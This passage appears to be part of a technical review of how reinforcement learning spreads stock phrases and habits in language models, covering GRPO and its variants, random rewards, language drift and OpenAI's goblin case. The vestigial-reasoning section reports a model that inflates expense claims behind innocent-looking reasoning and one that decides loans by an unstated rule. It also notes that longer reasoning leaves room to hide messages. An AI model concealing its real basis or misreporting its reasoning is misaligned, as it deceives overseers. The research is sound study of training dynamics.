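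Over 20 updates, the positively correlated features generally became more active and the negatively correlated ones less active. Most of this change happened in the first three to five updates, although accuracy kept improving afterward. The neutral features stayed close to their initial activity. At each update, the change estimated with the Price equation correlated at 0.98 with the measured change.

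That correlation mainly confirms that the sampling was precise enough, because the equation always holds. It is more informative that the correlations before training predicted the direction of the changes fairly well. What the features represent is unknown, so some of them may have helped to produce right answers. For example, the model had no earlier training in following instructions and saw four solved problems before each question, so it may have answered and then invented another problem. Because the scoring program read the last "Answer:" in the response, a feature active in that extra text would go with wrong answers because the extra text caused them. Learning to stop after the first answer would also fit the quick change at the start.

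None of the three experiments measured how often a stock phrase appeared. That would be simpler than tracking features, because counting a phrase requires no second network and no frozen layers.

### A style that spreads because it works

A large rise in a way of writing can have a straightforward cause even when it looks exactly like hitchhiking. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled every style available to the model. They used arithmetic modulo 11 with scrambled number symbols so that the model couldn't rely on what it already knew. The model had to apply a series of operations to a known number in some problems and recover an unknown number from the result in others.

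A solution could use forward reasoning, which applies the operations in order and suits the first kind of problem, or backward reasoning, which undoes them from the end and suits the second. The researchers first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,048 written solutions that used the two styles at random. The model then used either style regardless of the problem and got about 80 percent right. After GRPO with rewards for right answers, it used the suitable style and got at least 95 percent right on harder problems of both kinds.

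The researchers also varied the mix of problems. When 90 percent of the training problems suited forward reasoning, the model's use of it rose from half of its responses to about 90 percent. By the Price equation this is a covariance of 0.4, far larger than that in the disclaimer example. Someone who saw only the total might conclude that the model had been rewarded for a mannerism.

Sorting the responses by problem, however, shows that forward reasoning became the norm on one kind of problem and rare on the other, so its rate for a given prompt changed a great deal. If the style had merely accompanied success, those rates would not have changed. The style was also necessary, because models that had learned only forward or only backward reasoning hardly improved on the problems that didn't suit it. Their overall accuracy on the harder problems levelled off at about 60 and 50 percent, respectively.

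Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest that the same process could explain why reasoning models go back over their work more often after reinforcement learning. It could also apply to stock phrases that introduce a method. On problems where the successful solution starts with "Let's work backwards", the phrase has a positive exact advantage, and it will spread to the extent that the training set contains such problems.

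### From counting changes to finding causes

The Price equation can't forecast any of this. Calculating $\omega$ requires the probabilities after the update, and by then anyone can measure the phrase's rate in the new model directly. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way to account for changes. A forecast would need further assumptions about how the covariance will change during training, as it did for the features that stopped moving after a few updates. The equation is still useful for tracing a rise to particular responses, because the covariance is an average over them. For example, if most of the covariance comes from answers to medical questions, those answers are the place to look for a cause.

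Soubki and colleagues recommend watching for unwanted traits throughout training, and suggest that developers could penalize any that grow by subtracting from the reward. Such a penalty works on a stock phrase regardless of why it spread, but it also discourages the phrase where it is useful.

Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research are trying to measure more directly why traits spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework that quantifies which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The researchers checked it on different models and training pipelines. They focus mainly on misaligned traits, meaning tendencies that conflict with what developers want, and argue that a fix should address the pressure behind a trait. They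 also point out that arguments about why traits spread have so far been mostly qualitative, and the debate over reasoning text that serves no purpose is an example.

### Vestigial reasoning

Models that reason in writing before they answer often produce passages that seem to contribute nothing. One explanation is that training reinforces whatever reasoning appears alongside high rewards, and that some of this reasoning is vestigial, persisting after it is no longer useful.

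The main example is a model that approves or rejects loan applications. It is rewarded according to a rule it isn't told, such as approving Canadians and rejecting Americans. At first, some responses happen to approve a Canadian for an unrelated reason, such as a steady income, and training reinforces both the decision and the reasoning about income. Over time the model learns to decide by nationality, which it can do without mentioning it.

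Researchers tested whether the trained model still needed its reasoning by making it answer immediately. Most of its decisions stayed the same, and the small loss of accuracy could have come from the unfamiliar format. An informal experiment with expense claims had a similar result. It rewarded a model for larger claims and penalised it for openly planning to lie. The model wrote innocent reasoning but inflated the numbers, and it still inflated them when the researchers deleted the reasoning. In this experiment, though, the grader also scored the reasoning, so innocent wording earned a higher reward than admitting the plan.

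Making a model answer immediately shows whether it needs the reasoning to reach its answer, but only resampling would show whether the reasoning affects the answer when it is present. A model might base its answer on nationality when forced to answer at once, yet give a different answer after writing three sentences about income. Forcing an immediate answer also doesn't show how the reasoning became common.

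### Why training can keep text that it would not spread

The vestigial account seems to conflict with the fact that training gives no push, on average, to tokens that don't affect the reward. If the remarks about income never affected the loan decision, the average update would not have reinforced them, however often they appeared alongside rewarded approvals.

Correlation without causation is also rarer than the account assumes. As explained earlier, if responses with the same prompt and the same opening earn more reward on average when they go on to mention income, the mention must be the cause. Non-causal correlations can still arise across different applications, in text that comes after the decision, or by chance in a small sample.

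The two ideas fit together if the reasoning was useful once. Let $p$ be the probability that the model writes a certain piece of reasoning, and let $Q_1$ and $Q_0$ be the chances of a right decision with it and without it. The expected push on the log-odds of writing it is

$$p(1 - p)(Q_1 - Q_0)$$

Suppose that early in training the model writes about nationality half the time, and that doing so raises its chance of a right decision from 50 to 90 percent. The push is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1, so the reasoning becomes more common. Meanwhile, the model is learning to use nationality without mentioning it. By the time it writes the reasoning in 70 percent of responses, its accuracy without the reasoning might be 80 percent, and the push has fallen to 0.21 × 0.1 = 0.021. When both accuracies reach 90 percent, the push is zero. The reasoning no longer improves accuracy, but the reward doesn't discourage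 it either. How common it ends up depends on whether the model learned faster to use nationality by writing about it or without mentioning it.

This also explains why, when researchers varied the hidden rule, the trained model mentioned the relevant fact more often than before under some rules and less often under others, a finding that at first looks like evidence for mere correlation. If the rule is to approve applicants with a negative income, a model that mentions income will usually draw the sensible conclusion and get the decision wrong. The mention lowers the expected reward, so training correctly makes it rarer. Later, when the model has learned the odd rule without writing about it, avoiding the subject no longer helps, but the model still avoids it.

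The strong claim, that reasoning spreads even though it never helped, therefore needs one of the other causes, such as chance or the effect of one token's update on another. The weaker claim, that training fails to remove reasoning that once helped, follows from the mathematics. It could also apply to stock phrases. "Let me check that" may have prompted real checks early in training and survived after the model began checking without it.

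### Would a length penalty remove it?

Critics of the vestigial account reply that useless text shouldn't last if training penalizes length. With a length penalty, text that doesn't help the answer lowers the reward, so on average training makes that text less likely. Some well-known reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, had no length penalty in training, which may be why their reasoning is so long.

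GRPO can give even a tiny length penalty a large effect. If the penalty is 0.0005 per token and a group has four right responses, two with 100 tokens and two with 200, the rewards are 0.95, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.90. Dividing by their standard deviation of 0.025 gives the short responses an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1, a gap as large as the usual one between right and wrong answers. If only one response of each length is right, the two right answers get +1.05 and +0.95, so length hardly matters. The penalty therefore matters most on questions the model already answers reliably, where reasoning is also most likely to be vestigial.

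A length penalty works less well on a short phrase. Ten useless tokens lower the reward by 0.005 at this rate, and responses to the same question may differ by hundreds of tokens for other reasons. The expected update still makes the phrase less likely, but it is small compared with the noise. Long stretches of useless reasoning should disappear well before a habitual opening does.

The penalty also removes useful text if that text adds less reward than the penalty subtracts. The penalty for a 100-token check is 0.05, so judged by the raw reward, the check is worth writing only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than five percentage points. In the loan example, a penalty would probably eliminate the written reasoning, along with whatever it reveals about how the model came to decide as it does. Some safety researchers also oppose length penalties because a model under pressure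 to be brief might compress its reasoning into wording that people can't follow. They would rather accept longer text. Others answer that longer text gives a model more room to hide a message, since each word needs to carry less of it.

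## Habits produced by chance and by the update rule

A phrase can become more common even if it neither improves answers nor tends to appear in good ones. A training run samples only some of the responses the model could write, so a neutral phrase may happen to appear more often in the highly rewarded ones. These chance effects cancel on average, but may not cancel within a single run. The update rule also favours certain tokens and lengths regardless of what they contribute. Repeated runs help to separate the two causes, because chance makes a phrase more common in some runs and less common in others, while a bias in the rule tends to shift it the same way each time.

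### How chance pushes add up

Suppose each update changes the log-odds of a closing disclaimer by 0.01, up or down with equal probability. After 100 updates the typical distance from the start is only 0.1, because most of the steps cancel. The distance grows with the square root of the number of updates, so after 10,000 it is about 1. If the disclaimer's probability started at 60 percent, a drift of that size would raise it to about 80 percent or lower it to about 36 percent.

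The effect of a bias grows faster than the effect of luck. A push of 0.001 that always points the same way also adds up to 0.1 after 100 updates, but if it stayed that size it would reach 10 after 10,000. Luck can therefore dominate a short run, but even a slight bias can overtake it if the run is long enough.

The random pushes that training gives a phrase get smaller as the phrase becomes very common or very rare. Their typical size is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the phrase's probability. This factor is 0.49 at 60 percent and 0.10 at 99 percent. A phrase that has become nearly universal by chance tends to stay that way, because the model seldom writes an alternative for training to reinforce.

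Chance alone doesn't make common phrases more common on average. If the log-odds of a phrase used 10 percent of the time are equally likely to rise or fall by 1, its rate becomes either 23 or 4 percent, an average of almost 14. The same change takes a phrase used 90 percent of the time to an average of 86 percent. When a common phrase becomes more common in run after run, the cause is probably something other than chance.

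### What limits the drift

Larger groups make chance pushes smaller. Averaging over four times as many responses halves the typical push, so the disclaimer would drift by 0.5 in 10,000 updates instead of 1. A lower learning rate also reduces drift. If developers halve it and take twice as many steps, a consistent push adds up to the same total, but the typical drift falls by 29 percent.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, derive a similar rule for training on random rewards. Without clipping, the expected change in the policy's entropy from one update is approximately

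$$-\Phi\,\eta^2\,\frac{1 - 2^{1-G}}{G}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $G$ the group size and $\Phi$ a number that depends on how unequal the probabilities already are. Quadrupling the group from 16 to 64 cuts the change to about a quarter. With two possible tokens, entropy falls on average as long as the likelier one is below 82.4 percent, and rises above that.

A penalty for leaving the starting model pulls the model back more strongly the further it has moved. If the penalty removes 0.5 percent of the accumulated distance at each update, the disclaimer's random drift levels off at about 0.1, and the constant push of 0.001 can't move it further than 0.2. The penalty resists useful changes just as much. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains why developers often remove it when a program checks the answers. A learned reward model is accurate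 only on certain kinds of text, and the penalty keeps responses close to them. A rule-based checker doesn't have that limitation, and dropping the penalty saves memory. Without the penalty, however, nothing pulls neutral wording back to where it started.

### Random rewards that changed a model's habits

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested how training changes a model when the reward contains no information. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, using GRPO with 16 responses per question and no penalty for diverging from the starting model. In the random condition, each response had a 50 percent chance of earning a reward of 1, whatever it said. Other conditions rewarded right answers, wrong answers, or any answer in the required format. Before training, the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, was 49.4 percent.

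| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

The model's style changed too. Before training, 65 percent of its answers contained Python code, although it couldn't run code and had to make up the output. Random rewards raised that share to as much as 95.6 percent. Shao and colleagues counted responses that contained the string "python", so they measured a verbal habit directly. Rewards for right answers also raised the share at first, but it fell as the model got better at reasoning in words.

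Code happened to suit this model. Its answers were right 60.9 percent of the time with code and 28.0 percent without. If those two rates had stayed the same, the shift towards code would have raised overall accuracy to

$$0.956 \times 60.9 + 0.044 \times 28.0 \approx 59.5$$

percent, about half of the observed gain. Making the untrained model start with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15 points, so code probably does help it. But a random reward can't detect that, and the same process could spread a harmful habit. One version of the open model OLMo2 used code in 98 percent of its answers, which were right 21 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for its answers without code.

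### The clipping explanation

With random rewards, the advantage doesn't depend on the text, so the expected update is zero. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping makes it nonzero. Their software made eight updates from each batch of responses, so from the second update onwards a token's probability could differ from what it was when the model wrote the response.

With a limit of 20 percent, clipping drops a token from the update once its probability has moved past that limit in the direction its advantage favours. If the probability has risen past the limit, only negative advantages still count, and they push it back down. The reverse holds if it has fallen past the limit.

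The two limits don't affect all tokens equally. A token that started at a probability of 85 percent can't reach its upper limit of 102 percent, so clipping can only push it up. A token that started at 2 percent reaches its upper limit at 2.4 percent and its lower limit at 1.6 percent. Shao and colleagues argue that, on balance, this favours what the model already tends to write.

In experiments by Shao and colleagues, the average probability of the tokens the model wrote rose with clipping and stayed fairly constant without it. They avoided clipping in three ways, by switching it off or by changing either of two batch sizes so that each batch was used for only one update. None of these reliably improved accuracy. Runs with clipping switched off were erratic, and a few reached high accuracy by chance. The researchers left the exact mechanism open in the first version of the paper, but in the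 abstract of their 2026 revision they present clipping bias as the explanation.

### Objections to the random-reward results

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that clipping affected at most 0.2 percent of tokens. By their calculation, the unclipped part of the training objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. The correction could still matter over many updates, because the unclipped part averages to zero and the correction may not. If the correction always pointed the same way, its accumulated effect would equal that of the unclipped part after about 17², or 289, updates. With eight updates per step, 300 training steps contain 2,400 updates.

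Chen and colleagues' experiments are a stronger objection. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it, the opposite of what Shao and colleagues found. But both groups agree that clipping concentrates the model on its likelier outputs. In Chen and colleagues' runs, entropy fell with clipping and rose without it. This is the most important finding for stock phrases, and it holds whichever group is right about accuracy.

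The results also vary between model families. Random rewards almost never helped the Llama and OLMo models that Shao and colleagues tried, but Chen and colleagues used them to improve a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Without clipping, its accuracy rose from 65.6 to 76.6 percent within 100 steps, then dropped sharply around step 150 as the gradients exploded. Chen and colleagues suggest that strong models benefit because random rewards mislabel fewer of their responses in a damaging way. But in their formula, random rewards give right responses no net advantage on average, regardless of the model's strength. Less damaging mislabeling could therefore explain why strong models train more steadily, but not why they improve.

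Another objection is that Qwen may have seen the test problems during training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6 percent of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60 percent of their text, compared with 3.8 percent for a Llama model. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Shao and colleagues similarly found that on the 2025 AIME, which is newer than the models they trained, rewards other than the right answer changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Chen and colleagues reply that contamination can't be the whole explanation, since their Llama model improved too. But they also report that its base model and its teacher both show contamination on MATH-500, which makes it a weak control.

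The starting score of 49.4 percent may also have been too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores reported in a group of papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised evaluations and found discrepancies. In one of Shao and colleagues' own tests, a prompt of meaningless Latin placeholder text raised the untrained model's accuracy to 68.8 percent, almost as much as training on random rewards did. The gain in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the model learned to reason better. The increased use of code is harder to dismiss, because neither a leaked test nor a low starting score explains why random rewards would make the word "python" more common.

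### Dividing by response length

Standard GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length. In the earlier example, this made disclaimers slightly rarer after right answers and more common after wrong ones. The effect is larger when the choice affects length more. Suppose a model stops after 100 tokens half the time and otherwise continues to 400, and the answer is wrong either way. With an advantage of −1, the expected push on the log-odds of continuing is

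$$0.5 \times \frac{-1 \times 0.5}{400} + 0.5 \times \frac{-1 \times -0.5}{100} \approx +0.0019$$

If the answer is right either way, the push is −0.0019. The update therefore reinforces any wording that prolongs a wrong answer, whether it is a real check, an empty "Wait" or another disclaimer.

The responses of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, grew steadily longer during training, which many people took as a sign of better reasoning. Liu and colleagues argue that this bias may account for part of the growth. Their corrected method, Dr. GRPO, removes the divisions by length and by the standard deviation. It stopped wrong responses from growing longer, while reasoning performance stayed about the same. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in several popular open-source versions of PPO, although PPO's formula doesn't include it. They suspect that programmers carried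 it over from pretraining software, where all the texts in a batch have the same length, so the division is harmless.

Other measurements support this. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a method that trains on both right and wrong responses produced longer outputs than one that trains only on right ones. *R²PO* (2026) reports that after 100 steps of GRPO, wrong answers to 100 school arithmetic problems had grown from an average of 281 tokens to 295, while right answers stayed at about 212. But the problems a model still gets wrong after training may be the harder ones, which could also explain such a small increase.

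### Dividing by the standard deviation

Liu and colleagues call the extra weight that GRPO's other division gives to very easy and very hard questions a difficulty bias.

This bias can favour a phrase that does more harm than good. Suppose a stock opening raises the chance of a right answer by 4 percentage points on questions the model gets right 95 percent of the time. On an equal number of questions that it gets right half the time, the opening lowers the chance by 6 points. Without the division, the combined effect is 0.04 − 0.06 = −0.02, and training makes the opening rarer. The standard deviation of the rewards is about 0.22 on the easier questions and 0.5 on the others, so with the division the combined effect is approximately

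$$\frac{0.04}{0.22} - \frac{0.06}{0.5} \approx 0.18 - 0.12 = +0.06$$

and training makes the opening more common, although it lowers the model's accuracy. Such a phrase would be an unearned habit that comes from the update rule and not from the grader. It would also appear in repeated runs, so repetition alone wouldn't distinguish it from a phrase that helps.

### Averaging over responses or over tokens

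DAPO pools all the tokens in a group. *λ-GRPO* (2025) describes this as spreading the weight evenly across tokens, instead of making the tokens of a long response share one reward. Suppose a group has two right responses of 100 tokens each and two wrong ones of 400 tokens each.

| Method | Weight of a token in a right response | Weight of a token in a wrong response | Total weight of the wrong responses |
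|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.0025 | 0.0006 | 50% |
| DAPO | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 80% |

If all four responses open with the same token in the same context, DAPO's pushes on that token cancel exactly, but GRPO's leave a net weight of almost +0.004, because the two right responses each push it up by 0.0025 and the two wrong ones each push it down by only 0.0006. Over many groups this averages out if the opening affects neither correctness nor length, because any other opening gets the same bonus when the model writes it. But it adds noise to wording that good and bad responses share, which comparing them would otherwise leave unchanged.

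DAPO's formula still has a small length bias, because it divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which includes the response being scored. If the other three responses have 900 tokens between them, each token in the fourth gets a weight of 1/1,000 if that response has 100 tokens and 1/1,300 if it has 400. A token in the shorter response therefore gets 1.3 times the weight, compared with 4 times under GRPO.

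The lengths in this example are plausible. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong responses tended to be longer than right ones when a small Qwen model was trained with GRPO's averaging. Pooling then gives wrong responses most of the weight, so the update mainly pushes the model away from what it wrote.

DAPO also loosens the upper clipping limit from 20 to 28 percent. A token with a 2 percent probability can then rise to 2.56 percent instead of 2.4 before it stops contributing. A token at 85 percent still can't reach its limit. This reduces the advantage that clipping may give to common wording, but doesn't remove it.

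### Clipping single tokens or whole responses

Group Sequence Policy Optimization, or GSPO, which Alibaba's Qwen team introduced in 2025, clips whole responses. It uses one ratio for each response $y$,

$$\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

which is the geometric mean of the token ratios. Suppose one token in a good response has risen from 2 to 3 percent and nothing else has changed. That token's ratio is 1.5, so clipping by token removes it from the update and keeps the rest. In a response of 100 tokens, GSPO's ratio is 1.004, and in one of 20 tokens it is 1.02. With a limit of 1.01, the long response would still count in full, while the short one would drop out entirely. Sequence clipping is therefore more tolerant of a single large change in a long response.

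The two methods also treat stock phrases differently. Clipping by token limits rare words whose probability is rising quickly, but not the predictable words in a stock phrase, because a token already at 99 percent can't rise by the fifth needed to trigger clipping. GSPO either counts the whole response, including any stock phrase, or drops it all from the update.

GSPO still divides by length. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GSPO clips a much larger share of tokens than GRPO does. The paper argues that length bias matters little in GRPO, because the contributions of right and wrong responses roughly balance, but that it affects GSPO training more.

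### Drift away from ordinary language

Reinforcement learning can also make wording stranger. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, give an example in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. They studied the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, in training that rewards only the answer. They define language drift as

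$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big) \right]$$

Here $P_{\text{human}}$ is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write for prompt $x$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from this distribution, and is infinite if the model assigns zero probability to something people might write.

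Their first theorem shows that drift can grow without limit while the expected reward never falls. The proof uses a policy that always writes the least human-like reasoning possible, followed by the answer most likely to be right. Mixing more and more of this policy into the starting model makes ordinary reasoning vanishingly rare, but it doesn't lower the expected reward, because the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning. A second theorem shows that imitating written examples keeps drift below a fixed limit, because the model must keep assigning those examples a reasonable probability.

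The first theorem shows what the reward permits but doesn't predict what an update rule will do. Sullivan and Koller say that this kind of training makes drift possible but doesn't by itself cause it. The reward does nothing to bring neutral wording back once it drifts, as with the disclaimer when there is no penalty.

Under a third theorem, any limit on drift also limits the highest reachable reward. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers can't keep reasoning readable without losing some performance. But their definition counts being right more often than people as drift. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90 percent of the time, and a model reasons in exactly their words but is right 99 percent of the time. Its drift is 0.14. With the same wording, drift rises to 1.06 at 99.9999 percent and becomes infinite at 100 percent. Sullivan and Koller answer that if human reasoning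 usually leads to a wrong answer, a model that gives the same reasoning and then the right answer must be using the words in a new sense. That is plausible for very hard problems, but the theorem doesn't quantify the reward lost by keeping reasoning readable to a given degree.

### When the odd wording appeared

To test when drift happens in practice, Sullivan and Koller trained three small base models on school arithmetic, with five runs of reinforcement learning (DAPO) and five of imitation for each. Other language models read part of the reasoning, without the question, and guessed the answer it was leading to. More accurate guesses counted as greater legibility. The last two rows of the table compare versions of similar accuracy. They show legibility after reinforcement learning minus legibility after imitation, summed over the partial readings.

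| | Llama, 1B | Gemma, 1B | Qwen, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training | 2% | 1% | 20% |
| Accuracy after imitation | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Accuracy after reinforcement learning | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Difference in legibility to other kinds of model | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| Difference in legibility to the same model from other runs | −0.15 | −0.14 | +0.39 |

Reinforcement learning made the reasoning less legible only in Llama and Gemma, for which the task was new. Before training, Qwen gave the right answer to another 41 percent of the questions but then went on to invent further questions, so the checker read the wrong answer. Much of what Qwen had to learn was to stop after answering. Sullivan and Koller conclude that odd wording appears when a model has to discover new behaviour, and not when training only brings out what it can already do.

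This conclusion rests on a single comparison of three models that also differ in other ways. Poor legibility can also come from muddled reasoning. One of the Llama model's responses confused the price of a dog with the price of grooming it. The imitation runs were also trained on standard worked solutions, a style probably familiar to the reading models.

Llama and Gemma models from different runs had more trouble following each other's reasoning after reinforcement learning than after imitation, which suggests that each run drifted in its own direction. Chance would produce this pattern, and Skinner's account of the pigeons predicts it.

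Sullivan and Koller didn't count repeated phrases, and a response can contain a stock hedge and still be legible. Their first theorem is consistent with a hedge in every response, as it is with gibberish, because a model that never writes a response without the hedge also has infinite drift. But the theorem can't be used to predict which of the two will appear. If separate runs drift in different directions, drift is also a poor explanation for phrases that many chatbots share, such as "It's important to note", and a better one for private jargon like "owner-gated".

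## Stock phrases, hedges and disclaimers that graders prefer

Chatbots from different companies overuse many of the same expressions, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. *Antislop* (2025) compared the writing of 67 language models with human writing and listed each model's 120 most overused words. "Flickered" was on the list for 98.5 percent of the models. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that words for care, emphasis and importance were among the most overused in several languages, although the tokens differ between languages.

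Models could share such habits because they were trained on similar text or on each other's output. Their graders may also favour the same phrases. A phrase that graders favour raises the score by itself, so it would become more common even if training credited each token only for its own effect on the score.

### ChatGPT's goblins

The best-documented case is the word "goblin", which nobody meant to encourage. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained after the launch of GPT-5.1 that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The increase didn't seem alarming until GPT-5.4, a few months later, when mentions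 of the creatures became even more common.

OpenAI then noticed that the goblin mentions clustered among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Its instructions described an enthusiastic mentor who should "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

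The instructions explained some of this, but not why the word became more common from one model to the next. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare responses from reinforcement learning that contained creature words with responses to the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than those without in 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI audited.

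That reward applied only when the prompt contained the Nerdy instructions. Yet as mentions rose in responses to those prompts, they rose by nearly the same proportion in responses to prompts without the instructions. An update that adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of a rare word in every context would have this effect. Adding 1.1 to the log-odds roughly triples the word's rate, whether it starts at one response in 100 or one in 10,000.

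The model's outputs also became training examples for supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate written responses. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's examples and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Because reward had made these words common in the outputs, training the next model to imitate them made it more likely to use the words too.

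OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, after which GPT-5.4's mentions of creatures dropped. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creatures, and it filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy setting. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction forbids talk of creatures unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's question.

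### What credit assignment had to do with it

OpenAI gives two slightly different explanations for the tic. In one, it says it unknowingly gave "particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures", which would make the words grader-favoured. In the other, its description of the feedback loop, it says that playful style was rewarded and some of the rewarded examples happened to contain the tic, which would be hitchhiking.

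If the grader rewards only playfulness, and "gadget" would make a joke just as playful as "goblin", uniform credit doesn't raise the probability of "goblin" on average. For "goblin" to become steadily more likely at that point in the joke, the goblin version has to score higher. OpenAI compared responses to the same task, so easy tasks can't explain the difference in scores, but a response with a goblin in it may also be more playful elsewhere. Replacing the goblin with another playful word and scoring the response again would show whether the word itself raised the score, but OpenAI doesn't report doing so. Still, the preference appears in three quarters of the datasets, which suggests that the grader is mainly responsible.

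Coarse credit may have helped determine which creature became the model's habit. If the grader gave higher scores to whimsical metaphors in general, chance differences in the early samples could have led to goblins rather than wizards. But finer credit would not have kept the habit within the Nerdy setting, because it would still have credited "goblin" there, and the same weights produce ChatGPT's other responses.

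*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) created a similar situation on purpose, using judges with a hidden liking for an animal. In one experiment, rules kept the animals' names out of the responses, but 17.1 percent of the candidate responses contained words that imply a slug. A judge with a slug persona scored these about 0.15 standard deviations higher than other responses to the same prompt, and the student model's learned preference was tied to the same words. In a comparable experiment, such words were equally common early on, but the judges didn't score responses containing them differently, and the researchers could not establish that the preference had reached the student.

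### Words that raters slightly prefer

"Delve" became notorious as a chatbot word in 2024. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) investigated whether such words come from human feedback. They had two versions of a small Llama model continue 9,853 abstracts of medical papers from 2020. Meta trained the Base version only to predict text, while the Instruct version was also trained to follow instructions and match preferences. The preference training used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model.

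The Instruct version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the Base version, and "underscore" 124.9 times, compared with 4.3. Of the 814 words that Instruct used significantly more than Base, 813 were also more common in Instruct's text than in the abstracts' real second halves. Some words made the list for reasons unrelated to taste, such as "radar", which appeared because a few of the abstracts were about radar and only the Instruct model stayed on the subject.

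Juzek and Ward then tested whether people like these words. They had the Instruct model write many versions of the same abstracts and selected 30 pairs of similar length, each with one version that had many of the words and one that had few. They recruited 400 participants, mostly in Africa, because technology companies often hire raters in poorer countries. After they discarded nearly half the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, 4,039 ratings remained. Raters chose the version with more of the words 52.4 percent of the time.

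One exception was "nuanced", the word that had grown most. Raters chose the wordier-sounding version 46.6 percent of the time when it contained "nuanced" and 54.5 percent of the time otherwise. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word stood out. Their earlier study with 201 participants in India, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), had pointed to a similar dislike of "delve", and they left that word out of the new experiment. Raters may have liked such words before the words became known as signs of AI writing. But the comparison covers few pairs, and the researchers hadn't planned it.

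### From a slight preference to a strong habit

A preference of 52.4 percent looks too weak to matter, but training can amplify it. When developers penalise drift from the starting model $\pi_0$ with strength $\beta$, the policy with the best balance of reward and drift is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

If a phrase adds $\Delta$ to the score of any response that contains it, training multiplies its odds of appearing by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. A 52.4 percent preference corresponds to a lead of $\log(0.524/0.476)$, or about 0.1, under the formula used to train reward models. If a single phrase accounts for the whole lead and $\beta$ is 0.05, the phrase's odds rise by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, which takes it from 1 percent of responses to 7 percent. With a penalty half as strong ($\beta = 0.025$), it ends up in more than a third of responses.

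The formula describes the target policy of training, which is the same for DPO. This target doesn't depend on how credit is assigned to individual tokens. Finer credit might get the model to that policy with less noise, but the policy would still produce the phrase just as often.

### Length, lists, jargon and vagueness

Reward models can also exaggerate or reverse human preferences. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested four open reward models on pairs of responses that differed mainly in one trait. They made the pairs with the double rewriting method from *RATE*, so that incidental corrections wouldn't distort the comparison, and had people judge 100 pairs for each trait.

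The reward models preferred the response with a list 89.5 percent of the time. People usually preferred the list too, disagreeing with the reward models on about 15 percent of those pairs. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. In an example of vagueness, the vague answer says that exercise supports health and improves well-being, while the specific one explains that it lowers the risk of diabetes by reducing fat around the organs. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters may penalise vague statements less because such statements are harder to prove wrong.

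Some of these preferences were already present in the reward models' training data. When only one of two responses used jargon, human raters had chosen it 54.4 percent of the time, and when only one used a list, they had chosen it 65.5 percent of the time. On the rewritten pairs, such traits had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

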